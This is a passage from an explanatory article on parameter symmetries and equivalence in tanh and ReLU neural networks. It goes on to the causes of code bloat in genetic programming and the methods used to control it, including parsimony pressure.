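No stage changes the function, so networks with the same standard form are equivalent. Conversely, if two networks are equivalent, the first stage leaves irreducible networks that compute the same function, and by Sussmann's theorem these can differ only by swaps and flips. The second stage removes the flips and the third removes the swaps, so both networks end up with the same standard form. An earlier algorithm, by Stefan Rüger and Arnfried Ossen in 1997, only fixed signs and sorted, so it could fail to recognize equivalent networks that contained padding.

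Like the reducibility conditions, the test requires exact equality, so it cannot tell whether two networks are nearly equivalent.

### Moving between equivalent networks

The 3.7 billion equivalent settings of an irreducible ten-neuron network are isolated points, so gradually changing the parameters from one setting to another changes the function along the way. Adding a single redundant neuron makes the network reducible. Farrugia-Roberts proved that, for any reducible tanh network with one hidden layer, a path made of straight segments joins any two equivalent settings without changing the function.

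The redundant neuron serves as temporary storage. While its outgoing weight is zero, it can take on a useful neuron's incoming weight and bias. The useful neuron's outgoing weight can then move gradually to the redundant one, as in a split. This leaves the original neuron with zero outgoing weight, so its incoming weight and bias are free to change. Swapping two neurons this way takes three transfers.

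If at least half of the neurons are redundant, there is room to store all the useful ones at once, and seven straight segments are enough to connect two networks that compute the same function, however large the networks are. Networks A and B each have four neurons and need only two, so the result applies to them. The following path leads from A to B without changing the function.

| After segment | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Output bias |
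|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (A) | (2, −1, 1) | (4, 2, 1) | (1, −2, −1) | (0, 7, 5) | 1 |
| 1 | (2, −1, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | (0, −2, −1) | (0, 7, 5) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, −1, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | (0, −2, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, −1, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | (0, −2, −1) | (2, −1, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | (0, −2, −1) | (3, 2, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (2, −1, 1) | 1 |
| 5 | (−3, −2, −1) | (0, 2, 1) | (−2, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | 1 |
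| 6 | (−3, −2, −1) | (0, 0, ln 2) | (−2, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| 7 (B) | (−3, −2, −1) | (5, 0, ln 2) | (−0.5, 1, −1) | (−1.5, 1, −1) | −2 |

The odd-numbered segments shift outgoing weight between neurons that are equal up to sign, or between a constant neuron and the output bias. The even-numbered segments change only the incoming weights and biases of idle neurons. Equivalent networks have the same error, so the error that gradient descent minimizes is constant along the whole path.

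### ReLU neurons that face the other way

A ReLU neuron is active on one side of its kink. Reversing the signs of its incoming weight and bias makes it active on the other side, and because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, this changes the network's function by a straight line. Reversing several neurons at once can therefore leave the function unchanged if the lines add up to a constant, which the output bias can absorb. For example,

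ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) + 1.

Both sides equal 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and both equal 3 at x = 3. The graph has two kinks, so no network with one hidden ReLU neuron can compute it. Yet no swap or rescaling turns one side into the other, because the neuron with its kink at 0 is active for positive x on the left-hand side and for negative x on the right-hand side.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that this identity is the only source of symmetry in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, apart from swaps, rescaling and the padding that almost any activation function allows. The proof relies on the fact that only another neuron with its kink in the same place can cancel a neuron's kink. Reversals require a coincidence among the weights, and for almost all settings of the weights, swaps and rescaling are the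 only symmetries.

### Hidden symmetries in deeper ReLU networks

A hidden symmetry is any symmetry of a ReLU network other than a swap or a rescaling. How much hidden symmetry there is can vary within a single architecture. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons and a final ReLU on the output:

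ReLU(e·ReLU(ax + b) + f·ReLU(cx + d) + g).

If d is −1 and the other six parameters are 1, the graph is flat up to x = −1, has slope 1 up to x = 1 and has slope 2 after that. A graph of this shape is described by five numbers (two kink positions, two slopes and a height), so two of the seven parameters are free. This freedom comes from rescaling the two hidden neurons. But if c and f are 1 and the other five are −1, the network computes ReLU(x − 2). Two numbers describe that function, so five parameters are free. The final ReLU removes the first hidden neuron's contribution and the second neuron's kink.

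Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, list four ways in which hidden symmetries arise:

- A neuron in a later layer may never be active. For instance, if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it always returns zero, because the previous ReLU layer sends it no negative numbers.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active at the same time, which leaves the weight between them partly free. In ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(x − 5)), the weight w can be any number up to 1. The inner neuron ReLU(x − 5) is active only for x above 5, where the outer neuron always returns zero. Both neurons may still be useful elsewhere in the network.
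- A later ReLU may flatten detail that earlier layers produced, as in the example with ReLU(x − 2).
- The outputs of a layer may fill only a flat slice of the space available to them. The boundary between a later neuron's active and inactive sides can then tilt around the line where it crosses the slice, since no input reaches the rest of the space.

The first of these is a kind of padding, but the second does not require any superfluous neuron.

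To see how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick estimated the number of independent ways that small parameter changes can alter the function in randomly initialized networks. Their results suggest that the probability of a network having no hidden symmetry falls towards 0 as depth increases, and rises towards 1 as the input dimension and width grow together.

They also set out to prove that some settings have no hidden symmetries at all, provided that no hidden layer is narrower than the input. The proof relies on a lemma that lists geometric conditions under which hidden symmetries are supposed to be impossible. Ramakrishnan contradicts the lemma with a network that meets the conditions:

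ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6.

Reversing all three neurons and changing the output bias to −10 gives the same function. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, for example, the original network returns 0 + 0 + 0 − 6 = −6 and the reversed network returns 2 + 1 + 1 − 10 = −6.

There is more support for the theorem's conclusion than for the lemma. One month after Ramakrishnan's paper, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has identifiable parameter settings, meaning settings that the function determines up to swaps and rescaling. These settings fill a whole region of the parameter space, so they are not rare. The functions of such an architecture can therefore vary in as many independent ways as it has parameters, minus one for each hidden neuron. For example,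 a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 25 parameters and 6 hidden neurons, so its functions can vary in 19 independent ways.

But Grillo and Montúfar also found regions in which the network has no redundant neurons and still has a continuous hidden symmetry. Removing all redundant neurons makes the parameters of a tanh network with one hidden layer unique up to swaps and flips, but it doesn't guarantee uniqueness in deep ReLU networks.

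### A complete answer for two hidden layers

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) works out all the symmetries for one class of deep networks. These networks have two hidden layers, and the third layer is the output. The first hidden layer must be a bottleneck, meaning that it is no wider than the input. The parameters must also be generic, meaning free of special coincidences that almost never occur in randomly drawn parameters.

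One of the symmetries they discovered occurs when the second hidden layer hides a kink of the first. Take the network

ReLU(u − v − 1) + ReLU(2u − v − 4), with u = ReLU(x₁) and v = ReLU(x₂).

The first-layer neuron u has its kink at x₁ = 0, but both second-layer neurons return zero unless x₁ exceeds 1, and in that range u equals x₁. The kink can therefore move without affecting the output. Replacing u with ReLU(x₁ + t) and the biases −1 and −4 with −1 − t and −4 − 2t gives the same function for every t ≥ −1. For example, at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, the two terms are 3 and 5 whether t is 0 or 10. No smaller network of this type computes the function, so removing padding would not eliminate this freedom.

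If the second hidden layer has only one neuron, there is also a discrete version of the symmetry. For example,

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1).

The second inner neuron has reversed direction, and a change in the first makes up for it. If the second layer has two or more neurons, their visible kinks fix the direction of the hidden one, so only its position can change.

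Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved that for first hidden layers with at least two neurons, the signs of the second layer's incoming weights and biases determine whether the parameters are identifiable. They are not identifiable if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. A second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never active.
2. A second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It is always active, so its ReLU never changes anything, and a change in the output bias can offset a change in its own bias.
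3. All second-layer neurons have a positive weight on the same first-layer neuron, and all their other weights and biases are negative. This is the case in which the second layer hides a kink.

With two neurons in each hidden layer, the second layer has four incoming weights and two biases, which gives 64 sign patterns. Of these, 34 meet none of the conditions, so about 53% of random settings are identifiable if positive and negative signs are equally likely. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, the share is about 99%. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which hidden symmetries became less common as networks got wider.

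Because the list of symmetries is complete and explicit, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two generic networks of this type compute the same function. The result does not extend easily to other architectures. For example, if the first hidden layer is wider than the input, its outputs form a patchwork of regions, and the number of cases to check may grow exponentially. Gegenfurtner and colleagues cite evidence from complexity theory that their class of networks is close to the limit of what a fast algorithm can handle.

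An algorithm also cannot test a deeper network for identifiability by checking its layers two at a time. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks with three hidden layers in which the first and second layers together are identifiable, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not. This happens because earlier layers limit which inputs reach the later ones. For instance, if a neuron computes y = ReLU(1 − u) and the next computes ReLU(y − 2), the second is active when u = −3. But if u comes from an earlier ReLU neuron, it is never negative, so y never exceeds 1 and the second neuron is never active. For networks with polynomial activation functions, checking pairs of layers can establish that the whole network is identifiable.

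Zhang and Bölcskei characterize all the ReLU networks, of any depth, that compute a given function, for inputs between 0 and 1 and under a mild condition that excludes degenerate networks. They translate each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the axioms of the logic, extended to allow real-valued weights, turn one formula into the other in finitely many steps. The theorem sets no limit on the number of steps.

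Their description also covers networks of different depths. For example,

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both networks return 0 for negative x, x itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for larger x. The network on the left has two hidden layers with one neuron each, and the one on the right has a single hidden layer with two neurons. The function has two kinks, so one neuron is not enough. So even the smallest architecture for a function, measured by number of neurons, is not always unique.

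### Searching for more symmetries

For most other architectures, nobody knows whether the list of symmetries is complete. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (September 2026), Zhao, Walters and colleagues search for new ones automatically by training a neural network to propose changes to another network's parameters. They reward changes that preserve that network's output and combine consistently when applied one after another. To check the method, they confirmed that it recovered known symmetries, including the rescaling of ReLU neurons.

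The new symmetries it found are weaker, because they preserve the output only on a fixed batch of inputs. Such symmetries are plentiful when a hidden layer has more neurons than the batch has inputs. Suppose the batch has k inputs. Changing one neuron's incoming weights alters the output on each of them, but adjusting the outgoing weights of k other neurons can usually cancel these changes, since this amounts to solving k equations with k unknowns. In a small test with one input, the transformation changed the weights by a median of 12% with almost no effect on the output for that input, but the output changed much more on new inputs.

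Zhao, Walters and colleagues also tried the method on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They changed selected weights in one layer by a median of 0.069% while trying to preserve the model's output on a fixed text of 16 tokens. The output changed about 129 times less than after random changes of similar size. By the strict definition, however, the original and altered models compute different functions, and the search does not establish whether transformers have further symmetries that hold for every input.

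## Why do evolved programs grow without getting better?

In genetic programming, candidate programs usually grow much larger over a long run. Some of this growth is useful, since a better answer may need more code. The rest is bloat, which uses up memory and computing time and can halt the search.

John Koza's 1992 book on genetic programming contained many evolved programs with pieces that he could delete without changing the results. Two years later Peter Angeline called such pieces introns, after the parts of a gene that cells cut out before they make a protein. Researchers agree that introns pile up in evolved programs, but disagree about whether they make programs grow or merely fill the space that growth creates.

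### Two kinds of useless code

Sean Luke and Liviu Panait give the example (+ 4 (* 0 (+ x 9))), where each operator comes before its arguments. In ordinary notation this is 4 + 0·(x + 9), which equals 4 for every x, so a single node could replace all seven. The expression has the same form as a network with an idle neuron, where x + 9 corresponds to the neuron, 0 to its outgoing weight and 4 to the output bias. Any other expression built from these operators could replace x + 9 without changing the result.

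The subtree x + 9 is inviable code, meaning that no change inside it can affect the output. The 0 is unoptimized code, meaning that a programmer could simplify it away but changing it can still affect the output. If a mutation turns the 0 into 1, the program computes x + 13. Another example of unoptimized code is x·x − x·x, which contributes nothing as a whole, like a cancelling pair of neurons, but a change to either half alters the result. Some authors call both kinds introns, while others use the word only for inviable code.

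### No growth without selection

*Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) concluded that selection for fitness causes the growth. Langdon and Poli evolved programs that steer a simulated ant along a broken trail of food on a grid, and measured fitness by the amount of food the ant eats. They compared runs in which fitter programs were more likely to become parents with runs in which fitness played no part. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Walter Tackett had found in 1994 that average growth was proportional to selection pressure and that bloat disappeared when the search did not use fitness.

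When parents are chosen at random, crossover alone produces no trend in program size. The subtrees it removes and the subtrees it inserts come from the same population, so their average sizes are equal over many crossovers. The average program size may still drift up or down by chance.

Tackett's own explanation was hitchhiking, an idea from research on genetic algorithms. When a useless piece of code sits next to a useful one, crossover often copies both, so selection for the useful piece spreads the useless one too. This accounts for the role of selection. But crossover also deletes code, and hitchhiking doesn't make clear why programs gain more useless code than they lose.

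The other theories also depend on selection, so the ant experiment cannot decide among them.

### Introns as protection against crossover

Once a population contains good programs, most crossovers make a child worse than its parents. Introns could reduce this damage. Suppose a program has 10 working nodes and 10 nodes of inviable code. A random crossover point falls in the working part half the time. If the program has 990 inviable nodes instead, the point falls there 1% of the time. The two programs have the same fitness, but the longer one has more undamaged children, so long programs spread. Tackett credited this idea to Andrew Singleton.

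Tackett also doubted that programs grow because growth protects them from damage by crossover. In one experiment, each pair of parents produced many more children than needed and only the best survived, which made crossover less destructive. If the explanation were right, the programs should have grown less, but they did not.

Terence Soule and James Foster got the opposite result with a different rule. They let a child into the population only if it was strictly better than its parent, and otherwise kept the parent. Growth fell sharply. Luke objected that this rule fills the population with copies of parents, which may only postpone the growth. Soule and Robert Heckendorn replied in 2002 with experiments on mutations that alter a single node. These mutations can damage a program without inserting a large new subtree, and the results again suggested that programs grow in response to destructive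 changes.

Luke's "marking" experiment tested the protection explanation more directly. His system identified the inviable code in each tree and barred crossover from entering it, so having a lot of it no longer offered any protection. The amount of inviable code dropped substantially, but the trees grew even more, because they accumulated unoptimized code instead. Protection may explain why inviable code multiplies, but these runs are strong evidence that trees can grow without that protection.

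Markus Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf identified neutral crossovers, which leave fitness unchanged, rather than destructive ones as the main cause of growth in linear genetic programming, where a program is a list of instructions rather than a tree. Most of the theory of protection comes from linear genetic programming, so the theory's supporters can argue that Luke's result doesn't carry over, but this finding counts against the theory there too.

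### Removing code is riskier than adding it

Soule proposed a second mechanism, removal bias. In 4 + 0·(x + 9), a crossover inside the inviable subtree x + 9 can remove at most three nodes, because a larger cut would include the multiplication. But it can insert a subtree of any size. Replacing x + 9 with an expression of 200 nodes still gives 4. If the children that survive are mostly those whose fitness has not changed, they will gain more code than they lose, on average.

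To test this, Soule relaxed the strict rule to also accept children exactly as fit as their parents. Programs had grown very little under the strict rule, but now they grew substantially, though less than with standard crossover. This difference is consistent with removal bias, because only the relaxed rule accepts neutral insertions.

Luke's objection about copied parents applies here too, because the strict rule copies more of them. Soule could answer that average fitness still improved faster under the strict rule than with standard crossover. A completely stalled search is therefore unlikely to explain the slower growth, but this result doesn't show how much the copying contributed to it.

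Soule and Heckendorn also found that crossovers tended to do more harm when they removed larger branches, while the size of the inserted branch made little difference. Removal bias requires this asymmetry. The bias could also operate in unoptimized code, in which case Luke's marking would not prevent it.

### More long programs than short ones

Langdon and Poli proposed that programs grow because a given function usually has many more long versions than short ones. Once a search has found a good program, it rarely finds a better one, and selection discards the worse ones. The remaining new programs are about as fit as those already in the population, and a search with no preference for length will mostly find long ones. This explanation doesn't depend on introns shielding anything.

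Suppose, for example, that the only operators are + and *, and every leaf is x or 0. The table shows the number of possible trees, where x + 0 and 0 + x count as different trees.

| Operators | All trees | Trees that compute 0 | Trees that compute x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 | 12 |
| 3 | 640 | 320 | 104 |

No tree can produce the constant 1, so a product never equals x. Any tree that computes x and has at least one operator must therefore be a sum with x on one side and 0 on the other. With one operator, the only such trees are x + 0 and 0 + x.

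With two operators, one side of the sum is a leaf and the other has one operator. If the leaf is x, the other side must be one of the four trees that compute 0: 0 + 0, x*0, 0*x or 0*0. If the leaf is 0, the other side must be x + 0 or 0 + x. That makes six trees, and swapping the sides gives six more, for a total of 12.

With three operators, there are two ways to divide the remaining two:

- One side is a leaf. The leaf x can go with any of the 32 two-operator trees for 0, and the leaf 0 with any of the 12 for x. That makes 44 trees, or 88 with the sides swapped.
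- Each side has one operator. Two trees compute x and four compute 0, which gives eight combinations, or 16 with the sides swapped.

In total, 104 trees with exactly three operators compute x. If a search is equally likely to arrive at any of the 119 trees that compute x with up to three operators, it has an 87% chance of arriving at one with three. The 119 trees have 2.8 operators on average, even though the single leaf x computes the same function with none.

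However, the count alone doesn't explain the ant experiment. The number of all trees also rises steeply, from 2 to 640, so the same reasoning would predict growth even without selection. But without selection the average size stays steady, because crossover recombines trees already in the population rather than picking uniformly from all possible trees. Explaining bloat therefore also requires an account of how the search moves from one program to the next.

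Langdon (1998) tested this by solving the ant problem with several search methods and two kinds of mutation. Some of the methods, such as hill climbing, improve a program by changing it repeatedly, without breeding a population. With the unbiased mutation, bloat occurred as predicted. With the other mutation, designed to be neutral with respect to length, bloat disappeared in the methods without a population but still occurred in populations. Langdon concluded that bloat has two causes: search operators without a length bias tend to sample bigger trees, and competition within a population favours longer programs because they can usually reproduce more accurately. The second cause resembles the theory of protection.

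Although Soule's earlier experiments had supported protection, Langdon, Soule and colleagues also found it an incomplete explanation in *The Evolution of Size and Shape* (1999). They argued that bloat occurs mainly because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length.

### Deeper changes do less damage

Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, put the emphasis on where a change occurs. Changes deep in a tree tend to affect fitness less than changes near the root. Consider

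1 + x·(1 + x·(1 + x·x))

at x = 0.5, where it equals 1.8125. Replacing the outermost 1 with x lowers the result by 0.5. Replacing the last x with 1 raises it by only 0.0625, because two further multiplications by 0.5 shrink the effect.

Changes tend to fall deeper in larger trees. In a full binary tree with seven nodes, a randomly chosen node is on average 1.4 levels below the root. With 127 nodes, the average is 5.1. Crossover is therefore less likely to seriously harm a child of the larger tree. Deep cuts also tend to remove small branches, so this theory includes a form of removal bias.

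This explanation fits the marking experiment well, because barring crossover from inviable code doesn't stop large trees from having deep nodes elsewhere. Luke concluded that introns don't cause bloat and that size itself allows inviable code to spread.

### A steady supply of short programs

The most recent of the main theories, crossover bias, starts from the distribution of sizes. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, gave theoretical and experimental evidence that standard crossover pushes a population towards a particular mix of short and long trees. If every operator takes two arguments, the share of trees with n operators approaches

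Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) · C(2n + 1, n) · (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ · pⁿ,

where C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1, and p depends on the average size.

For p = 1/3, the average tree has five operators, but 22% of the trees are single leaves, 15% have one operator and 11% have two. A few very large trees balance these small ones. Crossover leaves the average unchanged but produces many programs too short to do much.

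Dignum and Poli (2007), in *Generalisation of the limiting distribution of program sizes in tree-based genetic programming*, analysed how this affects bloat. Selection discards the short, unfit programs, so the average size of the parents rises. Crossover then spreads the sizes out around the new average, and selection discards the short programs again. The earlier target, x² + x + 1, needs three operators. If selection discarded every tree in the example with fewer than three, the average would rise from five operators to 8.9.

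Several findings support this account. Populations that start close to the limiting distribution bloat more readily than those created by the usual methods. Smaller populations bloat more slowly. A limit on program size can even speed up growth early in a run, because it helps small programs multiply.

Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008), in *The impact of population size on code growth in GP*, acknowledged that the theory implicitly assumes a population large enough to contain all the relevant program sizes, and that it doesn't explain what it means for short programs to be unfit. The mechanism it describes also cannot be the only cause of bloat, since Langdon's 1998 experiments produced bloat with mutation.

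### Can bloat continue forever?

Most experiments stop within a few hundred generations. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) ran some for up to 100,000. The task was the 6-multiplexer, a logic problem in which two input bits determine which of four other bits to output. A program that gets all 64 possible inputs right cannot improve further. The main runs had populations of 500 and used crossover without mutation.

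In the first run, generation 312 was the first in which all 500 programs had a perfect score, but the programs kept growing until one reached the limit of a million nodes in generation 5,355. Very little of this code affected the output. A typical program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 did. The working instructions were close to the root and changed little over thousands of generations.

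When all programs have the same fitness, selection can't favor any of them, and average size rises and falls much as it does without selection. But crossover still occasionally breaks a program. Each new generation needs 1,000 parents, each the winner of a tournament among seven programs. A defective program therefore takes part in about 14 tournaments and almost always loses. Defective programs tend to be small, so removing them slowly raises the average size.

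Langdon examined 6,695 defective children of perfect parents in a typical run. In 90% of cases, the parent that supplied the root was smaller than average. Just over half of the children were smaller than that parent, and 30% were larger. Damaging crossovers tended to remove more code than they added, as removal bias predicts, but the parent's size mattered far more.

These runs also suggest a possible reply to Luke's marking experiment. Inviable code alone could not explain how rarely crossover damaged the large trees. Most of the protection came from subtrees that returned the same value for all 64 inputs and usually still did so after the code inside them changed. Over 500 generations, 99.6% of crossovers altered only code inside such a subtree. Barring crossover from inviable code would therefore not necessarily remove this protection.

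Langdon proposed that growth should lose its driving force when trees become so large that crossover damages less than one working core per generation. This gives a rough limit:

tree size ≈ population size × size of the working core.

With 500 programs and a core of 497 nodes, the estimated limit is about 250,000 nodes. For ten test runs with populations of 50 and no imposed size limit, Langdon expected a limit near 25,000 nodes, but the largest trees had between 3.6 million and 115 million. By the end of each run, average size had fallen to between 0.01% and 6% of that run's maximum. The median of the average sizes across all the runs was 42,507 nodes, so the estimate was a fair guide to typical size but not to peak size.

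Both the growth and the collapse make sense if tree size follows a random walk once the trees are very large. If the walk takes the population back to small trees, crossover damages more of them, and selection raises the average size again.

*Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) extended the experiments to a million generations and to a problem with continuous values, in which programs had to approximate x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. Fitness on this problem can improve by tiny amounts almost indefinitely, and in populations of 4,000 it usually improved hundreds or thousands of times. Those runs therefore show both bloat and some real progress.

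Between generations 10 and 1,000, program size in these populations grew roughly as a power of the number of generations, with exponents from 1.1 to 1.9. A random binary tree with s nodes has a depth of about √(2πs), and evolved trees have a similar shape. A tree of depth 100 therefore has about 1,600 nodes, and doubling the depth quadruples the size. In earlier experiments, depth increased by about one level per generation. At that rate, size would grow roughly as the square of the number of generations, which explains the exponents close to 2.

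Very small numbers of less fit children were enough to sustain growth. In one run with a population of 500, fitness last improved in generation 108,763. Over the remaining 2,819 generations, an average of only 0.38 children per generation were less fit, yet the average tree doubled in size.

The longest runs had populations of 48. In one of them, from generation 19 onwards, the best program returned about 0.077 whatever the input. Its fitness stayed the same for the rest of the million generations, while trees grew to tens of millions of nodes. Ten of the eleven small-population runs repeatedly grew and collapsed, and the other settled on trees of five nodes. Seven ran out of memory, with the largest trees approaching 400 million nodes. Langdon and Banzhaf left open whether bloat must eventually stop in continuous problems, because crossover was still producing both small improvements and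 damaged children.

### Evolved networks and programs written by language models

The counting argument should apply to evolved neural networks too, since padding gives a function many large versions. But growth in such networks isn't always evidence of drift. The original version of NEAT has mutations that add neurons and connections but none that delete them, so its design favours growth. A fair test for drift would need mutations that remove parts as readily as they add them, and a comparison with runs where fitness plays no role.

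Language models can also be used to evolve programs. The system asks a model to rewrite a promising program, rather than swapping random subtrees, then tests the result and repeats. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) tracked the code through such runs on three classes of benchmark problems. The models tended to write more complex code with repeated prompting, and in some cases the extra complexity hurt performance. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) uses a language model to evolve selection rules for genetic programming. To control bloat, it limits code length in the prompt and also selects for short code, since the generated code sometimes exceeds the limit.

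Code can also grow when a model keeps extending its own work. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which AI agents repeatedly add to their earlier solutions. Verbosity increased in most of these sequences. Instructions about quality improved the agents' initial code but did not slow the later decline. This suggests that some of the growth in evolved code may come from how models write code, although it is not bloat in the evolutionary sense because the agents were not competing in a population. The review identifies training methods that reward longer answers as a plausible cause of the verbosity, but the studies it cites did not test how those methods affect code quality.

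In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection and had language models mutate programs repeatedly. In 87% of the sequences, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared, and most of the variation was in the leaves. Ordinary subtree mutation showed no comparable convergence. The experiment was about variety, not size, but it casts doubt on applying Langdon and Poli's count directly to these systems. A search that keeps returning to a few templates won't necessarily drift towards long programs just because there are more of them.

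## How is bloat held down in genetic programming?

Some methods forbid programs above a certain size, and others shorten the code directly. Many apply parsimony pressure, which makes larger programs less likely to become parents. This approach follows naturally from the research on causes, since bloat depends on selection under all the main theories.

### Limits on size and depth

The simplest method is a hard limit on a program's depth or number of nodes. The system checks each child after crossover or mutation. If the child is too large, many systems put a copy of a parent into the population instead.

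Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, point out a flaw in this rule. Parents close to the size limit have oversized children most often, so the system copies them most often, and the population fills with programs just below the limit. A better rule is to give the oversized child a fitness of zero, or to discard it and try again with new crossover points or new parents.

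Limits also affect the shape of programs. Trees become bushy under a depth limit, with most branches reaching the maximum depth, and long and stringy under a size limit. A depth limit alone still allows a lot of bloat, since a binary tree with 17 levels can have 131,071 nodes.

A size limit that is too tight excludes every solution. Poli and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the smallest solution and adding 50% to 200%. The target x² + x + 1 needs seven nodes, so the limit would be between 11 and 21. The smallest size is usually unknown, and finding a good limit takes trial and error.

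Crossover and mutation can also be designed to limit growth. Size-fair crossover removes a random subtree and inserts one that is not much larger. Hoist mutation replaces a subtree with a smaller part of itself. For example, it can turn 4 + 0·(x + 9) into 4 + 0. Shrink mutation replaces a random subtree with a single leaf.

Luke and Panait's experiments showed that a depth limit combined with parsimony pressure (a penalty on size) generally works better than either does alone. When they compared nine methods for controlling bloat on four problems, with populations of 1,000, they added each one to a depth limit of 17.

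### A price for every node

Linear parsimony pressure subtracts a fixed amount from a program's fitness for each node. If f is the original fitness, with higher values being better, and ℓ is the number of nodes, selection uses

f − c·ℓ,

where c is the parsimony coefficient. The system still needs the original fitness to recognize a solution when it finds one.

The target is again x² + x + 1, the error is summed over 21 points from −1 to 1, and f is minus the error. The table shows the penalized fitness of four programs for three values of c.

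| Program | Nodes | Error | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + (x + 1)·x) − 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 | −27 |
| 1 + (x + 1)·x | 7 | 0 | 0 | −7 | −21 |
| x + 1 | 3 | 7.7 | −7.7 | −10.7 | −16.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 11.0 | −11 | −12 | −14 |

Without a penalty, the two exact programs tie. With c = 1, the shorter one wins. With c = 3, the constant 1 wins, although it doesn't use its input. The switch happens at c = 11/6, or about 1.83, where the penalty on the shorter program's six extra nodes equals the constant's error of 11.

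If c is very small, programs can still bloat. At c = 0.001, a hundred useless nodes add only 0.1 to the penalty, so a program with them beats a short one if its error is lower by 0.2.

The right value depends on the problem and the operators available, and it can change during a run. For example, summing the error over ten times as many points would make it about ten times larger, which would move the switch to near c = 18. Terence Soule and James Foster found in 1998 that parsimony pressure often worsened average results because some populations failed completely, which hid the success of others. The average over many runs is therefore a poor guide to how the method performs in a typical run.

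One way to choose c is to measure size and error in the same unit. Hitoshi Iba and colleagues did this in the 1990s with description length. They added the number of bits needed to write down the program's tree to the number needed to write down its errors, so an extra node improves the total only if it removes more bits from the errors than it adds to the tree.

### Setting the coefficient automatically

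Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, derived a formula for recalculating c in every generation so that the average program size stays the same.

The derivation assumes that crossover is symmetric, meaning that the choice of crossover points doesn't depend on which parent comes first. The subtrees that crossover inserts are then, on average, the same size as those it removes, so the expected average program size in the next generation equals the average size of the selected parents.

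Suppose there are N programs with sizes ℓᵢ and fitness values fᵢ, and that a program's chance of selection is proportional to its fitness. Write μ for the average size and F for the average fitness. Each time the system selects a parent, it picks program i with probability fᵢ/(N·F), so the expected size of a parent is the average of ℓᵢ·fᵢ divided by F. Subtracting μ gives

expected change in average size = (average of ℓᵢ·fᵢ − μ·F)/F = Cov(ℓ, f)/F.

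The covariance Cov(ℓ, f) is positive if larger programs tend to be fitter and negative if they tend to be less fit. The formula is a case of Price's theorem from evolutionary biology, under which selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness (*The Price equation program*, 2018). Here the trait is program size, and relative fitness is f/F.

Now replace f with f − c·ℓ. The covariance becomes

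Cov(ℓ, f − c·ℓ) = Cov(ℓ, f) − c·Var(ℓ),

where Var(ℓ) is the variance of program size. This is zero when

c = Cov(ℓ, f)/Var(ℓ).

The same ratio is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size. The penalty removes this linear trend, so size no longer gives an advantage on average.

For example, four programs might have an average size of 6 and an average fitness of 8. If the covariance of size and fitness is 3 and the variance of size is 5, then c = 3/5 = 0.6.

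| Size | Fitness | Fitness − 0.6 × size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.6 |

Without the penalty, the expected average size of the next generation is 6 + 3/8 = 6.375 nodes. With it, the expected average is exactly 6. But the five-node program now scores higher than the nine-node program, even though the nine-node program is the best at the task. The method holds the average size steady whether the growth is bloat or makes the programs better at the task.

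For this reason the user may want to let programs grow for part of a run. If the average should change by d, the same algebra gives

c = (Cov(ℓ, f) − d·F)/(Var(ℓ) − d·μ).

In the example, d = 0.375 gives c = 0, since that much growth happens without any penalty.

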